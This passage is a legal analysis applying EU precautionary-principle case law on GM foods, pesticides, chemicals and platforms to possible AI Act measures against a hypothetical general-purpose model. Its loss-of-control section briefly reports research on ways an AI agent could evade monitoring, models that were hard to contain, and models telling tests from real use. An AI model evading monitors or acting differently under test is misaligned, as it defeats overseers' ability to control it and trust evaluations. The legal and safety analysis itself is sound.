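In August 2000 Italy suspended trade in foods made from several kinds of genetically modified maize. The foods had reached the market through a simplified procedure for foods "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. Italy's national health institute had found modified proteins in them, but concluded that they did not appear to endanger people or animals, according to the case note *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*.

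In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the Court of Justice accepted that a state could suspend foods containing an unfamiliar protein as a precaution. But the state needed detailed grounds, and according to the Court's press release, the risk could not be purely hypothetical or rest on unverified suppositions. The Court left the final decision to the Italian court. An unfamiliar protein is only a property of the food, so to show a risk, Italy needed evidence that the protein might harm someone who ate it.

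Two weeks later, in Commission v Denmark (C-192/01), the Court ruled against a broader measure, Denmark's ban on foods with added vitamins and minerals unless Danes had a nutritional need for the added nutrients. Too much of some vitamins is harmful, but Denmark applied its rule to every added nutrient, whatever the level of risk. The Court held that a lack of nutritional need does not show that a nutrient is dangerous. A state has to identify the possible harm to health and assess it using the most reliable and recent research. If the results remain inconclusive but real harm is likely should the risk materialise, the state may act.

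The Court did accept one of Denmark's arguments, that a state may consider the combined effect of all the sources of a nutrient, including future sources that it can reasonably foresee. This is useful to a regulator of AI models, because many of the products built on those models do not exist yet.

Fidenato (C-111/16), decided in 2017, shows that an authority can need more evidence than the precautionary principle alone requires. In 2013 Italy banned growing MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the Union had authorised, and prosecuted the farmer Giorgio Fidenato for planting it. Italy relied on studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission had already told Italy that it saw no urgency, and the European Food Safety Authority later found nothing new in the studies. The regulation on genetically modified food allowed emergency measures only where a serious risk was "evident".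 The Court held that Italy could not use the precautionary principle to avoid that condition, partly because the maize had been through a full scientific assessment before its authorisation.

### Residual risk and the duty to investigate

In all these cases, companies or farmers accused authorities of doing too much. People who live near a dangerous installation usually complain that authorities did too little, and their cases show how much risk a state may leave in place.

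Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed this question in its 1978 Kalkar decision, which concerned a planned fast breeder reactor. The court upheld the statutory rule that a reactor could be licensed only if the operator took the precautions required by the current state of science and technology. It reasoned that, because human knowledge has limits, a legislature that had to rule out every danger with absolute certainty would have to forbid almost all technology. Under the decision, a danger that people cannot take seriously as a matter of practical reason is a residual risk that everyone has to bear.

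In 2000 a dam at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, Romania, burst and released water containing cyanide. A father and son who lived nearby could not prove that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma. In Tătar v Romania (2009), the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of their right to private life, because the danger was serious and the authorities had neither assessed it properly nor kept residents informed.

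Together, the two decisions suggest that an authority needs less evidence to investigate a risk than to restrict a product. If the Commission had early signs that Model M could help attackers, those signs could justify evaluating the model even if they were too weak to justify withdrawing it.

### A checklist for alleged AI risks

Whether the precautionary principle covers everything that the AI Act calls systemic risk is not settled. In Artegodan (2002) the General Court described it as a general principle of EU law that protects public health, safety and the environment. An attack on a hospital's computers fits that description well enough, but damage to public debate hardly does. For a risk within the principle's reach, the cases lead to these checks:

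1. Name the harm and each step that leads to it, as the parties did in Alpharma.
2. Find scientific support for every step. A missing rate need not be fatal, as in Pfizer, but a property such as Italy's unfamiliar protein is not enough.
3. Get the most thorough independent assessment that time allows, and use the latest research.
4. Answer the experts' reasoning at their own scientific level before departing from their conclusion.
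5. Say what level of risk is unacceptable, given how severe and reversible the harm would be.
6. Check whether the legal power demands more evidence than the general principle does, as in Fidenato.

The third check has a counterpart in the AI Act. The Act gives the Commission a scientific panel of independent experts, which can warn it about a model, and a board of member-state representatives. The board resembles the officials' committee in Alpharma, so a discussion there would not replace an expert assessment. The sixth check matters most when the Commission wants a provider to mitigate a risk. After an evaluation, the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93 only if the results give rise to "serious and substantiated concern".

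### Is a capability a risk?

Model evaluations mostly measure capabilities. A capability is a hazard in the sense used in *Pfizer*, so showing that a model has one is, on its own, evidence for only one step in the chain.

Farmers were already feeding virginiamycin to animals, so there was no need to predict whether exposure would happen. With AI models, the missing step is often a person's decision to do harm. The risks in the judgments above did not depend on a malicious user, but nothing in those judgments suggests that a risk becomes hypothetical because it depends on human choice. An authority can study that choice like any other step, by asking how many people have tried to cause the harm, what stopped them and whether the model removes that obstacle. A new capability can nearly complete the chain from model to harm when attackers are numerous and active, but the authority has more left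 to show when they are rare and face other obstacles.

Evaluators often switch off a model's refusals to find out the most it can do, while customers get the version that refuses. A test of the unprotected model is relevant if people can get round the refusals, or if the provider publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can remove them. Otherwise, the test overstates the present risk.

### Cyberattack

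The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models took over this one without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

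A provider would point out that the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. These are good reasons to be cautious about how often the models would succeed against a real company, but they don't make the capability doubtful.

The later steps have support as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by more than a hundred experts, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the news site Clubic, reported that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded software flaws. But because that share stayed constant while the number of recorded flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. That increase does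 not show that AI carried out the attacks, and defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws.

This risk is more than hypothetical for models as capable as the two that the institute tested, but that does not establish it for Model M. Alpharma allows an authority to reason from one product to similar ones. However, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the same network, so the Commission would need results for Model M itself or good evidence that it performs like the stronger models.

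### Help with biological weapons

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that their models would help novices. Being unable to exclude a risk is a sensible reason for a company to be careful, but as the basis for a legal restriction it has the same weakness as the "not excluded" passages in Pfizer.

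The best direct evidence on laboratory skill weighs against the risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, so the models made no measurable difference to the main result, though the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The study is already dated because much stronger models have come out since, and a trial with novices is weak evidence about trained biologists.

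People who intend to carry out biological attacks are rare, but they exist. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 and hurt nobody, because it had used a harmless strain. An AI model that could have corrected that mistake would have removed the main obstacle to the attack.

The probability is therefore in dispute. A court would probably still accept that the risk is more than hypothetical, because there is some evidence for each step and the harm could be enormous and irreversible. Pfizer is a close parallel, because the transfer rate was missing there. The Commission would have a much stronger case with a trial of current models than with the developers' statements alone.

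### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own for longer. That assessment predates the strongest current models, so an authority would have to check what has changed before relying on it.

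Some of the newer evidence concerns the barriers. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation group METR described several ways an AI agent could have evaded the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The finding does not show that any agent would try, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Axios went further in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models that were hard to contain or control in tests. A court would give a press report little weight, but the test results behind it could matter a great deal, and the Commission has powers to ask for them.

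Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which makes a reassuring result less reliable. But the lack of a bad result is still not evidence of danger, and an authority that treated it as evidence would be relying on conjecture.

The risk of a permanent loss of control remains disputed because there is little public evidence for the last steps, in which a system escapes oversight, keeps itself running and resists attempts to stop it. The Commission would do better to name a narrower risk, such as agents evading monitoring while they work on a company's systems. It could cite actual tests for that risk, which would probably be enough to justify further evaluation.

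### Large-scale manipulation

AI systems' ability to persuade people is well documented. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Manipulating a whole population takes more than a persuasive model, and the evidence for this risk is much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points.

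If the Commission alleged that chatbots could secretly shift the views of millions, this experiment would seriously weaken its case. A shift of one percentage point could still decide a close election, but the Commission would have to show that the effect lasts and that someone could produce it at that scale. Present evidence does not show that the risk of large-scale covert manipulation is more than hypothetical. Open persuasion has a large effect, but persuading people is not in itself a harm, and a measure against it would restrict speech and face strict review. A claim about fraud would be easier to support, because fraud has identifiable victims and losses that police and banks can count.

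## Designing a precautionary measure that survives review

An authority with enough evidence of a risk still has to choose a response, and a court can annul a badly prepared measure even if the risk is real. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lists what such a measure should look like. It is guidance and does not change the law, but courts and companies have cited it ever since. It was written for risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, and it has six criteria:

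- Proportionality: the measure fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk.
- Non-discrimination: comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- Consistency: the measure resembles those already taken in similar areas where the scientific data are complete.
- Costs and benefits: the authority compares the likely consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, including consequences that have no price.
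- Review: the authority re-examines the measure as the science develops.
- Evidence: the measure may make someone responsible for producing the missing data.

The Commission mentions responses short of a ban, such as provisional limits, tighter controls, advice to people at risk and research programmes. It accepts that doing nothing is sometimes right and that a total ban may occasionally be the only possible response.

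### Limits that can change

MMT is a manganese compound that raises the octane level of petrol. In 2009 the Parliament and the Council capped it at 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, because it might harm health and damage engines. Afton, a manufacturer, objected that the lower limit amounted to a ban and that no scientific evidence supported either figure.

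In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld limits on the fuel additive MMT even though the evidence was poor. The Court noted that no public or independent body had assessed MMT's effects on health. The industry's studies reached very different conclusions, depending on whether carmakers or MMT producers had carried them out. The Court gave weight to the fact that the limits were temporary. The Commission had to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012, and the limit then had to follow the results. It could fall to zero, but it could rise only if the risk assessment justified an increase.

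The Court reasoned that nobody could have the information needed to set a more precise limit while the nature of the harm was uncertain. Taken alone, that argument would justify almost any limit. It is more convincing here because little was at stake commercially. Afton's European sales in 2008 were under 0.5% of worldwide MMT sales, and Germany had already banned the additive. An equally unsupported limit on a product with a large European market would be easier to challenge.

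Gowan lost its case even though the scientific evidence was more clearly in its favour. It made fenarimol, a fungicide that the United Kingdom had assessed on behalf of all member states and recommended for approval. The remaining worry was that fenarimol might interfere with hormones, known as endocrine disruption. A scientific committee thought that reduced fertility in male rats was relevant to people, but an extra study on fish satisfied the assessors. In 2004 the Commission suggested a ten-year approval. After several member states objected, it cut the period to seven years and then to 18 months. The final directive allowed fenarimol only on a few crops, including tomatoes, melons and greenhouse cucumbers. It excluded Gowan's main markets, which included vines, apples and strawberries.

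In *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the favourable assessment did not bind the Commission. It also held that the concern about hormones was not purely hypothetical, partly because international guidelines for testing such effects were still unfinished. It found the restrictions necessary because the approval could be renewed and other crops could be added after a full assessment.

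That was little help to Gowan, because the 18 months had ended in June 2008 and the Court did not rule until December 2010. *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle*, an article in The Regulatory Review, objects that the Court never asked whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. The criticism is largely fair. Much of the research the Commission cited in court was about hormone-disrupting substances in general, and the Court did not require it to answer the British assessors with reasoning of a comparable scientific level, as the General Court had required in Pfizer. But the rat findings concerned fenarimol itself, so the Commission had more than a general suspicion.

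Restricting a product to assessed uses is an attractive precaution for a fungicide, because a regulator can list the crops. For Model M, it would mean allowing the tutor, the coding assistant and the hiring tool and forbidding everything else, which would stop Model M from being sold as a general-purpose model. The fenarimol directive also restricted *how* people could apply the product, for example by banning home gardening and aerial spraying. This is easier to copy, because a regulator could limit how customers access a model without knowing what each of them will do with it.

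### New products and their older rivals

Afton also complained of unequal treatment, because the legislature had not restricted other manganese additives. The Court of Justice rejected this complaint. Afton had not disproved the institutions' claim that nobody used or imported the other additives in the Union, so the situations were not comparable. A legislature can therefore start by regulating the products on the market.

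In Pillbox 38 (C-477/14), decided in 2016, a seller of electronic cigarettes objected to the rules in a 2014 directive. The directive capped the nicotine in the liquid at 20 milligrams per millilitre, restricted advertising and required companies to notify the authorities six months before launching a product. The company argued that electronic cigarettes, then a new product, were less harmful than tobacco and should not face rules that were in some respects stricter.

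The Court of Justice held that the two products were not in the same situation. Electronic cigarettes had different ingredients, people used them differently, and they were new enough that their risks still needed clarifying. Scientific uncertainty about a product can therefore be an objective reason to regulate it separately. An AI provider that complains that search engines or textbooks offer similar information without similar duties should expect the same answer. That answer gets weaker as evidence accumulates, and regulators who have years of data on how people use a model can no longer rely on its novelty.

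### Comparing action with inaction

In 2013 the Commission restricted four insecticides to protect bees. Three were neonicotinoids, made by Bayer and Syngenta, and the fourth was BASF's fipronil. The restrictions looked much alike, and the Commission adopted them within three months of each other. All three companies sued. The EU General Court's press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018) reports that Bayer and Syngenta lost entirely, while BASF won on most of its claims.

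Bayer and Syngenta were in a weak position because the legislation had changed. Since 2011 a pesticide could stay on the market only if bees' exposure was negligible or its use had no unacceptable effects on their colonies. Three new studies had raised concerns about low doses, reporting, for example, that fewer foraging bees found their way back to the hive. The Commission then gave the European Food Safety Authority about eight months to make a new assessment, which identified risks. The General Court found no manifest error and no breach of proportionality. It also upheld a ban on selling seeds already treated with the three insecticides, because otherwise existing stocks could have moved to member states that had not yet acted.

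Bayer appealed and lost again in 2021 (C-499/18 P), as reported in *European Court of Justice confirms 2013 restrictions on neonics* (2021), a statement by PAN Europe, a campaign group that had intervened against the company. The Court of Justice held that an authority does not have to delay a restriction just because ongoing studies might cast doubt on the existing data.

The General Court annulled the fipronil restrictions in BASF Agro (T-584/13) because the Commission had not compared how acting and not acting would affect the interests at stake. The court treated this omission as a breach of the precautionary principle itself. Authorities usually invoke that principle to justify a restriction, but here it also required the Commission to make this comparison.

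The duty is not demanding. Bayer and Syngenta had made the same complaint about the neonicotinoids, and in Bayer CropScience (T-429/13) the General Court explained that the Commission had to inform itself of the likely effects of acting and of not acting, good and bad, economic and otherwise, and take them into account. It did not have to produce a formal written study, or precise estimates where these were impossible. The Commission had met this standard for the neonicotinoids. For fipronil, a few pages on farmers' alternatives and on the harm to bees if nothing changed would probably have saved the measure. By the time BASF won its case, fipronil's approval had already expired, in 2017.

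### Who has to find the missing evidence

If a product needs permission before sale, as medicines and pesticides do, the company has to show that the product is safe. For other products, the Commission thinks the authority or the user may have to show that the product is dangerous. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer case by case, but the Commission rejects a general rule that would do so.

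Authorities often let a product stay on sale while requiring the company to collect data. The fenarimol directive required further studies on hormones within two years of the new test guidelines and yearly reports on operators' health. Sellers of electronic cigarettes must report their sales every year and say which groups, including young people, prefer which products. The Court of Justice upheld this duty in Pillbox 38 as a way of monitoring a new market.

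The worry that companies will produce evidence that suits them reached the Court of Justice through a vandalism case. Activists had damaged containers of weedkiller in shops in the French department of Ariège to warn customers about glyphosate, the most widely used herbicide. Mr Blaise and 20 others were prosecuted (European Court of Justice, 2019). They argued that the EU's pesticide regulation was invalid because it breached the precautionary principle, and the criminal court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

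*Fact or Fiction?* (Paulini 2020) sets out their four complaints: that the regulation did not define "active substance", took too little account of the combined effects of several chemicals ("cocktail effects"), let applicants supply the safety studies, and exempted finished products from long-term tests for toxicity and cancer. The Court of Justice answered the third complaint in Blaise (C-616/17), saying it is reasonable to make the company that wants to sell a product pay to prove it safe. But the authorities must also consider other evidence that contradicts the company's studies, and may not automatically give those studies more weight.

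### Complaints of too little protection

Blaise and his co-defendants lost on every point. The Court required the legislature to create a framework that gives authorities enough information to assess a pesticide's risks, and found that the regulation met this requirement. Paulini objects that the Court never really applied this standard. It checked that the rules were adequate in general but didn't examine how they worked in practice, although a committee of the European Parliament had found that both the regulation and its implementation needed improvement.

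Sweden had succeeded twelve years earlier with a narrower challenge. In Sweden v Commission (T-229/04), decided in 2007, the General Court annulled the Commission's approval of paraquat, another weedkiller. The Commission had stated that there was no sign of damage to the nervous system, but the assessment had not addressed published studies linking paraquat to Parkinson's disease. Farm workers' exposure was also a problem, because in a field study from Guatemala, one worker who used paraquat under the recommended conditions absorbed 118% of the level the assessors considered acceptable.

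That second point explains much of the difference between the two cases. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2021) argues that judges follow a "quantitative threshold" approach. They can determine whether a risk exceeds a level the authorities have set, but they will not decide whether society should accept an uncertain risk. Leonelli thinks this is legally sound, though it leaves out the most important political question. Leonelli and Paulini see the same gap on poor implementation, but Leonelli doubts that a court reviewing legislation could close it. The paraquat case supports this view, because Sweden won by challenging one approval and the evidence behind it, whereas the defendants in Blaise challenged the whole system.

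### Which failures lose cases

Authorities mostly lose because they skipped a step. The Commission lost on fipronil because it had not compared the effects of action and inaction, and on paraquat because it had not dealt with the Parkinson's studies. Omissions also decided the cases on returning lorries and the Munich microscope. No authority lost any of these cases because the judges thought its policy was too cautious.

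The science was no stronger in several cases that authorities won. The MMT limits had no independent health assessment behind them, and fenarimol had received a favourable one. Judges are clearly more willing to review whether an authority examined the evidence properly than whether it reached the right conclusion. This makes sense, since they are not toxicologists, but it also means that a mediocre measure can survive review if its file is thorough.

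Courts decide cases on substance mainly when the law contains something definite to check, such as the exposure level for paraquat or the strict conditions for emergency measures in Fidenato. A company planning a challenge should therefore look first for a duty that the authority skipped, then for a figure or legal condition that it ignored, and only then argue that the measure is excessive. A company that wants a lasting result has less reason to start with procedure, because the authority can complete the skipped step and make the same decision again.

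### The record behind the rules for general-purpose models

The Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act with the proposal in April 2021. The assessment compares ways of regulating AI systems, but it could not estimate the cost of Articles 53 and 55, which cover general-purpose models, because nobody had drafted them yet.

The Council noticed the gap, and its position of December 2022 would have applied high-risk duties to general-purpose systems only through a later Commission act, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. In June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament proposed direct duties for what it called foundation models. Negotiators agreed on the present duties in December 2023, and the plan no longer included the detailed assessment the Council had wanted.

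The precedents allow the legislature to depart from the Commission's impact assessment, though a provider would emphasise any such departure. In Afton, the assessment had envisaged neither a ban on metallic additives nor a numerical limit on MMT. The Court of Justice held that the assessment did not bind the Parliament or the Council, which were entitled to amend the proposal. For electronic cigarettes, the Commission had wanted to treat most of those containing nicotine as medicines, but the legislature wrote separate rules. In Pillbox 38, the Court held that choosing a different and even more burdensome measure than the one assessed does not in itself show that the legislature went too far.

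The legislature does need evidence that it actually exercised its discretion and considered the relevant facts. In Afton, the Parliament pointed to a workshop on MMT at which the company had spoken, and to a Canadian study published after the impact assessment. The Council cited earlier research and a declaration by scientists. Afton had asked the institutions for their scientific documents and received nothing on the risks of MMT, but the Court did not object because all these papers were public. That was generous, since a study's being public does not prove that the legislators read it. The 2024 judgment on lorries suggests that the Court now expects somewhat more.

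The Parliament and the Council could produce a respectable body of evidence on the risks of general-purpose models. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described how outside experts had tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. The Parliament's research service published a briefing on general-purpose AI that month. In November 2023 the Union and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The declaration is political and proves little, but the other documents were at least about the products being regulated. Recital 110 of the Act lists the dangers the legislature had in mind, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harm to democratic processes.

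There is less evidence about the burden. In June 2023 Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University graded ten providers against the Parliament's draft. They found large gaps in compliance but thought providers could feasibly close them. This is useful evidence that the duties were workable, but it doesn't measure what compliance would cost, and the final text differs from the draft. There seems to be no official estimate from the time of the burden that Article 55 imposes.

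That gap was fatal to the vehicle-return rule for lorries, but it would probably not be fatal to Articles 53 and 55. The lorry rule imposed one fixed and countable burden, a journey every eight weeks whether the lorry was full or empty, so the absence of any figures was hard to excuse. Article 53 mostly requires documents that a careful developer would keep anyway. Article 55 lets the provider choose its methods, and in 2023 the largest developers were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities and publishing some of the results. A court could accept these practices as information about the burden. This argument is weaker for a company that had no such practices, and weaker still if the Commission later reads Article 55 as requiring much more than the industry was doing when the legislature adopted it.

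As in Alpharma, evidence that appears after a measure is adopted cannot be used to defend or challenge it. A Commission decision on Model M in 2027 is a separate measure and needs its own current evidence.

### The chapter against the other criteria

The chapter easily meets some of the remaining criteria. It is among the milder precautions because it bans no model and requires no permission before release. It is also broadly consistent with the Union's rules for very large online platforms, which must assess and reduce systemic risks too, although regulators can measure how many people use those platforms.

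A complaint of discrimination would probably focus on open-source models, whose providers are exempt from some of the documentation duties. The exemption has an objective reason, because anyone can already inspect much of what the documents would contain. It does not cover models with systemic risk, so the provider of a closed competitor of Model M's size would gain nothing by challenging it. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. This difference is defensible because training is harder to document after it has happened, but an extension for older models alone would need a better reason.

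The Act's review clauses are weaker. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, whereas the Council's ban on virginiamycin required a review within two years and the MMT limits required a report after about three and a half. Five years is a long time for duties that depend on what the most advanced models can do. Several faster ways to update those duties partly make up for this. The Commission can change the compute figure and the lists of required documentation without new legislation, and a provider whose model it has designated as carrying systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 55 also refers to the state of the art, so the content of the duty changes as testing methods do. The Court of Justice accepted the possibility of renewal as a safeguard in Gowan, so it would probably find these mechanisms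 sufficient.

Advances in the state of the art can increase a provider's duties without any decision that the provider could challenge, but reducing those duties usually requires the Commission to act. The AI Office could correct this by stating, whenever it asks for a new kind of test, what result would allow the provider to stop running it.

The chapter places most of the work of producing evidence on providers. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to explain why the model should exceptionally not be classified. The Commission's guidance of 2000 allows the burden of producing evidence to be placed on producers for a defined group of products, and the provider is usually best placed to test its own model. The answer in Blaise on applicants' studies suggests that the AI Office cannot simply prefer the report from Model M's provider if independent researchers publish results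 that contradict it. The Office can run its own evaluation under Article 92 if it needs to resolve the conflict.

Comparing action with inaction will matter most for individual decisions. Suppose the Commission wants Model M's provider to block all requests to find flaws in software. Under the approach in BASF Agro, it should first consider how the block would affect customers who use the coding assistant to repair their own systems, and whether attackers would just move to another model. It should also consider what attackers could do if it left Model M alone. The answers may be rough, but if the Commission decided without any, it would repeat its mistake over fipronil.

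The opposite complaint, that the Commission has done too little about Model M, would be much harder to win. A member state could bring it, as Sweden did over paraquat, without showing that the decision affects it directly. But paraquat had an acceptable exposure level, whereas the AI Act does not say how likely a catastrophic cyberattack may be before a model has to leave the market. The judges would therefore have no figure to measure the risk against. If Leonelli is right about thresholds, a government would have to find a document that the Commission ignored, such as a warning from the scientific panel.

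## Regulating by property or size when uses are unknown

The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, above which the systemic-risk duties normally apply, but it does not specify how much risk from a model society should accept. This is a proxy threshold, which uses a measurable quantity in place of a risk that is hard to measure. EU chemicals law uses tonnage in the same way, and the law on online platforms uses user numbers. Chemicals law also classifies substances by the harm they can cause, whatever people use them for. Companies have challenged all these rules with much the same argument, that their own product was harmless in practice, and most have lost.

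### Chemicals that stay in the laboratory

When a substance is officially classified as able to cause cancer or damage fertility, for instance, suppliers must put the matching warning on the label. The Nickel Institute, an industry association, challenged the classification of several nickel compounds before the High Court in London, which referred the case to the Court of Justice as Nickel Institute (C-14/10). The association pointed out that three of the four nickel carbonates in dispute never left the laboratory. The directive's wording seemed to support the association, because it described the purpose of classification as identifying properties that may pose a risk "during normal handling or use".

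Bot (2011), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Bot delivered on 24 March 2011*, thought the association had confused hazard with risk, a distinction the General Court had already drawn in Pfizer. (An advocate general is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide.) A classification gives every user the same information about the hazard, and authorities can then choose different safeguards for different uses.

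The Court of Justice took the same view in July 2011, both in this case and in Etimine (C-15/10), a challenge to the classification of borates as toxic to reproduction. According to an abstract on InforMEA, an environmental law database, the Court held that authorities may assess a substance's hazard regardless of where people use it, how they come into contact with it and how much of it reaches them. The Court also rejected the complaint that it was disproportionate to classify the borates before new studies of exposed people were finished. Brick Court Chambers' *ECJ rules in chemical cases* (2011) notes that the judges gave the Commission broad discretion because the field was "in essence in a state of flux".

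In the nickel case, the Commission had not tested every compound. One of the main producers had told the Danish authorities that no data existed on how nickel hydroxycarbonate affects people, and had obtained an exemption from producing any. The experts instead used read-across, which predicts a substance's effects from data on similar substances. They considered the compounds similar because the nickel ion causes the harm, and compounds that dissolve equally well in water should release similar amounts of it. Bot left the scientific merits of the method to the experts, and the classifications were upheld.

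Article 53 of the AI Act follows a similar logic. Model M's provider has to tell downstream companies what the model can do and where it fails, and the tutoring company and the hiring company then deal with the risks of their own products. *Nickel Institute* offers good support for duties of this kind but weaker support for an order to block a capability, because Bot defended the classification as information on which others could base their own decisions. Some classifications, however, lead almost automatically to a restriction, because EU law generally bars the sale to the public of substances in the most serious categories for cancer and fertility.

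Read-across is harder to apply to AI models. It works for nickel compounds because they share the ion that causes the harm. Two models trained with equal amounts of compute have no known shared cause of harm, so test results for one are fairly weak evidence about the other. Read-across works better between Model M and a fine-tuned version of it, which starts from Model M's parameters.

### Titanium dioxide and dangers that depend on conditions

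In 2019 the Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint, medicines and toys, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The classification covered only powders in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less. Manufacturers and users sued, and in November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification (T-279/20 and two joined cases). The press release *The General Court annulls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) gives two grounds.

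The first concerned a study in which rats developed lung tumours. Such a study proves little if the rats' lungs were so full of dust that they could no longer clear it. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee had calculated how full the lungs were using the standard density of single particles. But the smallest particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense than single particles, so the lungs may have been fuller than the committee thought.

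The second ground was that the law required an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which the pigment did not have. The tumours appeared only when enough particles built up to overwhelm the lungs, and other poorly soluble dusts have the same effect.

France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment, but for a narrower reason, as *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains. The General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that was a scientific question. But the committee had failed to take the clumping into account, which was enough to annul the classification. The Court did not examine the second ground because it no longer affected the outcome.

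The meaning of "intrinsic" is therefore unsettled. Advocate General Ćapeta had argued that it includes hazards from a substance's particular form or use. A law firm from the winning side says in a press release on Mondaq that the General Court's narrower reading remains fully in effect. The Court of Justice has neither overruled nor endorsed that reading. Part of it is hard to reconcile with *Nickel Institute*, because the amount of dust in someone's lungs is a matter of exposure. The point about other dusts is stronger, because if any fine dust can cause these tumours, the danger comes from fine dust in general and the label on one pigment is misleading.

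Both arguments can also be made about AI models. Suppose Model M can break into a company's network only when someone connects it to hacking tools. Its provider could say that the danger lies in the tools. That argument is weak under the AI Act, because Annex XIII expressly includes the tools a model has access to among the criteria for designating it as carrying systemic risk. The provider would do better to show that many weaker models achieve the same result with the same tools. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a danger that almost any model creates would not meet that condition.

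The ground that decided the appeal is a warning for anyone who relies on one main evaluation. If Model M's training data had included the answers to a test, its score would overstate its ability. The AI Office would have to examine by how much, though it would not have to reach any particular conclusion.

### Registration by the tonne

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, companies must register a substance if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. The data requirements grow at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes the company generally needs a chemical safety report, and at the higher levels it may need long and expensive animal studies. Tonnage does not measure toxicity, so a mild substance sold in bulk can require much more data than a toxic one sold in small amounts. Companies can avoid some of the more expensive tests by showing that the substance's uses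 cause no significant exposure.

Makers and importers of polymers, the long molecules in plastics, do not have to register the polymers themselves. But above certain quantities they must register the monomers, the small molecules that bond to form polymers. In S.P.C.M. (C-558/07), a French maker of polymers for treating wastewater and three other companies objected to this, relying on two expert opinions from a Dutch research organisation. According to *Case C‑558/07, S.P.C.M. and others* (2009), a summary of the judgment, they argued that monomers lose their own chemical character once bonded and that polymers are generally stable and safe. They saw no sense in exempting the finished polymer but registering its harmless ingredients.

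The Court of Justice upheld the duty in 2009 under the lenient "manifestly inappropriate" standard. Because the purpose of registration is to collect information about substances, the Court did not need to find that bonded monomers were dangerous. The burden was also limited, since there are far fewer monomers than polymers and companies can share data to reduce the cost.

Importers also objected to having the same duty as European manufacturers, who know what is in their polymers, while importers depend on foreign suppliers to disclose it. The Court agreed that the two were in different situations but found an objective reason to treat them alike, because a lighter duty would have given importers an advantage over their European competitors.

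Of the chemicals cases, *S.P.C.M.* is the closest to the AI Act's chapter on models. The legislature faced a huge variety of finished products and placed a duty on their ingredients, which were fewer. Model M is likewise an ingredient of the tutor, the coding assistant and the hiring tool, and its provider can document it once for all three. The objection that most of those products are harmless would probably fail against a documentation duty, as it did for polymers. But the case does not show that a court would accept the same reasoning for a duty that costs much more than a registration file.

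### Zalando and the number that counted

The Digital Services Act of 2022 imposes extra duties on platforms that average at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about 10% of its population. Users include people who see information on the platform, even if they buy nothing. In April 2023 the Commission designated several platforms as very large, including the online shops Zalando and Amazon Store.

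Zalando sells fashion and beauty products, both from its own stock and from outside sellers through its Partner Programme. The Commission counted more than 83 million users. Zalando argued that only the Partner Programme was legally an online platform, and estimated the programme's audience at around 30 million based on its share of sales.

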